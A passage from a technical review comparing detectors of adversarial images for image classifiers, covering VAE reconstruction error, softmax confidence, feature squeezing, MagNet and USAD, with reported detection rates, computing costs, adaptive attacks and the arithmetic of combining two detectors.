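The paper counts a high figure in any row as a success. An attack detector should ideally have 0.5 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, and none of these scores comes close to that. Entropy would raise false alarms on ambiguous images, where the VAE raises few. On clothing shown to a digit classifier, the VAE is the worse of the two. So the kind of unusual image matters: strange-looking images trouble the VAE, and images that fit two classes trouble the classifier. (The VAE trained on clothing is no better than chance at flagging digits, probably because digits are so simple to rebuild.)

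Both methods also respond to harmless corruption. The published figures combine corrupted images that the classifier still labels correctly with those it mislabels, so the last two rows of expectations can't be tested separately.

The VAE does clearly better than entropy on attacked images, but entropy's figures depend heavily on the attack. The paper warns that a stronger attack could push the wrong class's probability close to 100% and make softmax scores useless. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) supports this with PGD attacks on 14 networks. As the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255, the AUC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.37 to 0.11 and then 0.02. At the highest limit, the attacked image therefore had higher confidence than the clean one in about 98% of pairs.

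A consistency check, which measures whether the classifier's decision stays the same after small changes to the image, had AUCs of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 on the same images. Measuring how far the same changes move the classifier's internal features gave higher AUCs, from 0.89 to 0.94. A poor result for softmax confidence is therefore not evidence that output-based detectors in general work poorly. None of these attacks was designed to evade the checks.

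A classifier can also be confidently wrong on clean images. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the maximum softmax probability separates a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUC of 0.85 on photographs with artificial weather effects. The AUC is only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. An attack detector is correct not to flag these photographs, since they have not been attacked.

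### Attacks at matched false-positive rates

The AUCs above don't give detection rates at a usable threshold. Xu and colleagues compared the detection rates of feature squeezing and MagNet on the same classifiers and attacked images, after adjusting feature squeezing to match MagNet's false-positive rate.

| Images | False positives, both | MagNet, successful attacks | Squeezing, successful attacks | MagNet, all attacks | Squeezing, all attacks |
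|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 95.6% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 50.5% | 61.9% | 50.4% | 60.9% |

MagNet did better on digits and feature squeezing did better on colour photographs, which fits the earlier calculation that a faint perturbation adds little to a photograph's reconstruction error. The comparison is limited because MagNet's autoencoders are not variational, and its CIFAR-10 version also compares the classifier's predictions, which makes it partly an output-based detector. The matching is also rough, since 0.40% of at most 1,000 clean digits is no more than four images.

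About 86% of the attacks on MNIST digits succeeded. The totals imply that MagNet flagged roughly 70% of the failed attacks, which left the classifier's answer unchanged, while feature squeezing flagged only about 10%. This agrees with the third row of expectations, because the autoencoder responds to the alteration itself, while the output check mostly responds when the alteration changes the answer. A harmless alteration of the same size could well set off the autoencoder too.

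The two detectors also miss different attacks. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), feature squeezing detected Carlini–Wagner attacks well but did poorly against FGSM and PGD, where its detection rate fell as low as 33%. MagNet showed the reverse pattern. An average over attacks therefore depends on how many of each kind the tester included.

No one appears to have published the full test described above, with a VAE and an output-based detector at matched thresholds and separate alarm rates for all four groups. It also appears that no one has directly compared a VAE with error-correcting output codes on the same attacked images, or with any softmax score on the same physically altered signs. The patch and Hadamard-code experiments used different images, attacks and tasks, so their published figures can't be used to rank the methods.

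### Separating a harmless change from an attack

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector separately on harmless changes and on attacks. The detector works on a batch of images instead of a single one, and compares the batch's features in a classifier's second-to-last layer with those of a reference set of clean images.

One part of the test compares how widely the features spread. It gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1 and defines the variance V as 1 minus the average similarity. The test statistic is

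VD = ( V(reference) − V(new batch) )²

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.8 in the new batch, the variances are 0.4 and 0.2, and VD is 0.04. The other part adds random noise to each image 200 times and compares how the features of clean and new images vary in response. To set a threshold, the program pools the reference images and the new batch, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger value than about 95% of the random ones.

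Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1 for the harmless change. It is a separate collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They tested batches of 50 images against 100 reference images. The attacked batches contained only PGD images with a limit of 4/255.

| Part of the test | False alarms on CIFAR-10.1 | Attacked batches flagged | AUC, attacked against CIFAR-10.1 | Attacked batches flagged at 1% false alarms |
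|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature spread | 9.75% | 100% | 1.0000 | 99.93% |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 0.9996 | 99.57% |

The harmless change raised the false-alarm rate above the planned 5%, but raising the threshold nearly eliminated false alarms and still caught almost every attacked batch. The AUC column compares attacks with *changed* clean images, a comparison most studies leave out. These results are very good for a mild change, but they don't show how the test would respond to snow or fog.

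Detection becomes much harder when attacks are rare within a batch. In a separate test with perturbations of up to 8/255, the combined detector flagged 65% of batches of 50 images when 10% of the images were attacked. When only 2% were attacked, or one image per batch, it flagged 5% of batches, which is no better than the planned false-alarm rate. Larger batches helped, but with 1,000 images per batch and 2% attacked, the detector still flagged only 11% of batches.

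Clean video would probably trigger the test of feature spread, because features vary much less across fifty consecutive frames of one stop sign than across a varied reference set. An engineer would need reference batches made from video too.

### Computing cost and retraining

A softmax score takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the probabilities. Feature squeezing runs the classifier again on each filtered copy but needs no new training. The Hadamard detector of Görnhardt and colleagues needs only one pass but requires a classifier trained with coded outputs.

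A VAE leaves the classifier unchanged but adds a second network to train and run. On an ordinary processor, Grewal and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per image for SelfOracle, 2.5 for an ensemble of five steering networks and 17.7 for an ensemble of 50. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128. SelfOracle also used 27.6 gigabytes of memory, against 1.4 for the large ensemble, but a small VAE should need far less, so the program itself may be the cause. The steering networks are also small, at about 4.7 megabytes each, so an ensemble of large image classifiers would need far more time and memory.

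Other reconstruction methods are slower. Kalaria and colleagues report 0.17 seconds per image for their conditional VAE and 2.8 seconds for Defense-GAN. Both would be too slow to check every frame from a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

The two types of detector also need maintenance at different times. A VAE may need new training images when the scenery changes, even if the classifier still works. When engineers update the classifier, an output-based detector needs at least a new threshold, but an ordinary VAE can stay as it is.

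### Exposure to adaptive attacks

An attacker can defeat a softmax score without knowing that it exists, by making the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. To get past a VAE, the attacker must also keep the reconstruction error low. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* suggests that such attacks are much harder, but Carlini and Wagner's success against MagNet gives reason to doubt this.

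Feature squeezing is somewhat harder to attack, because rounding colours to a few levels gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The adaptive attack that Xu and colleagues tested has to restart several times from random points. It takes about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times as long as the attack it builds on, though this would matter little to someone preparing a single sticker.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks designed to lower their own test statistics. With batches of ten attacked images, detection by feature spread alone fell from 100% to 19%, while the combined detector still caught 82%. A second adaptive attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, reduced the combined detector's detection rate to 45% even with batches of 50.

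### Combining two detectors

Since a VAE and an output-based detector miss different attacks, an engineer might run both. Suppose each catches 80% of attacks and has a 1% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. If the system raises an alarm when *either* detector fires, it misses an attack only when both miss it:

detection rate = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

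If it raises an alarm only when *both* fire, the rates are

detection rate = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a million images contain 100 attacks. The first rule gives about 96 true alarms and 19,900 false ones. The second gives 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which looks like a large improvement for a modest loss of detection.

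Real detectors are not independent, because the same image can be difficult for both. Fog, for example, can raise a VAE's reconstruction error and also make the classifier unsure. Suppose 2% of clean images are foggy, and each detector flags 40% of those, independently of the other, but only about 0.2% of the rest. Each detector still has an overall false-positive rate of 1%, but both flag 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.32%, of clean images, 32 times the rate under full independence. The million images would then produce about 3,200 false alarms, or 50 for each true alarm.

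Dependence between the detectors also affects how many attacks they catch together. Two detectors that each catch 80% of attacks could together catch 80% to 100% under the "either" rule and 60% to 80% under the "both" rule, depending on how much their misses overlap. Detectors that miss different attacks, as MagNet and feature squeezing did, gain more from the "either" rule and lose more under the "both" rule. An adaptive attacker needs to evade both detectors under the "either" rule but only one under the "both" rule.

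In the CIFAR-10 version of feature squeezing, the three filters caught 31%, 84% and 49% of successful attacks when each was used alone with its own threshold. If their detections were independent, the three together would catch about 94%, but the combined detector caught 84.5%. Part of the shortfall comes from applying a single threshold to the largest of the three scores. That threshold was 1.14, while the weakest filter's own was 0.33, so that filter rarely had any effect.

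An engineer can also combine the detectors' scores before setting a threshold, instead of combining their alarms. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this with a perceptual reconstruction error and the maximum softmax probability. The reconstruction error helps catch unfamiliar images that the classifier labels too confidently. An attack detector built this way would still need its threshold set on the combined score. It would also need separate false-alarm counts for fog, dirt and harmless stickers, because anything that raises one of the component scores can raise the combined score.
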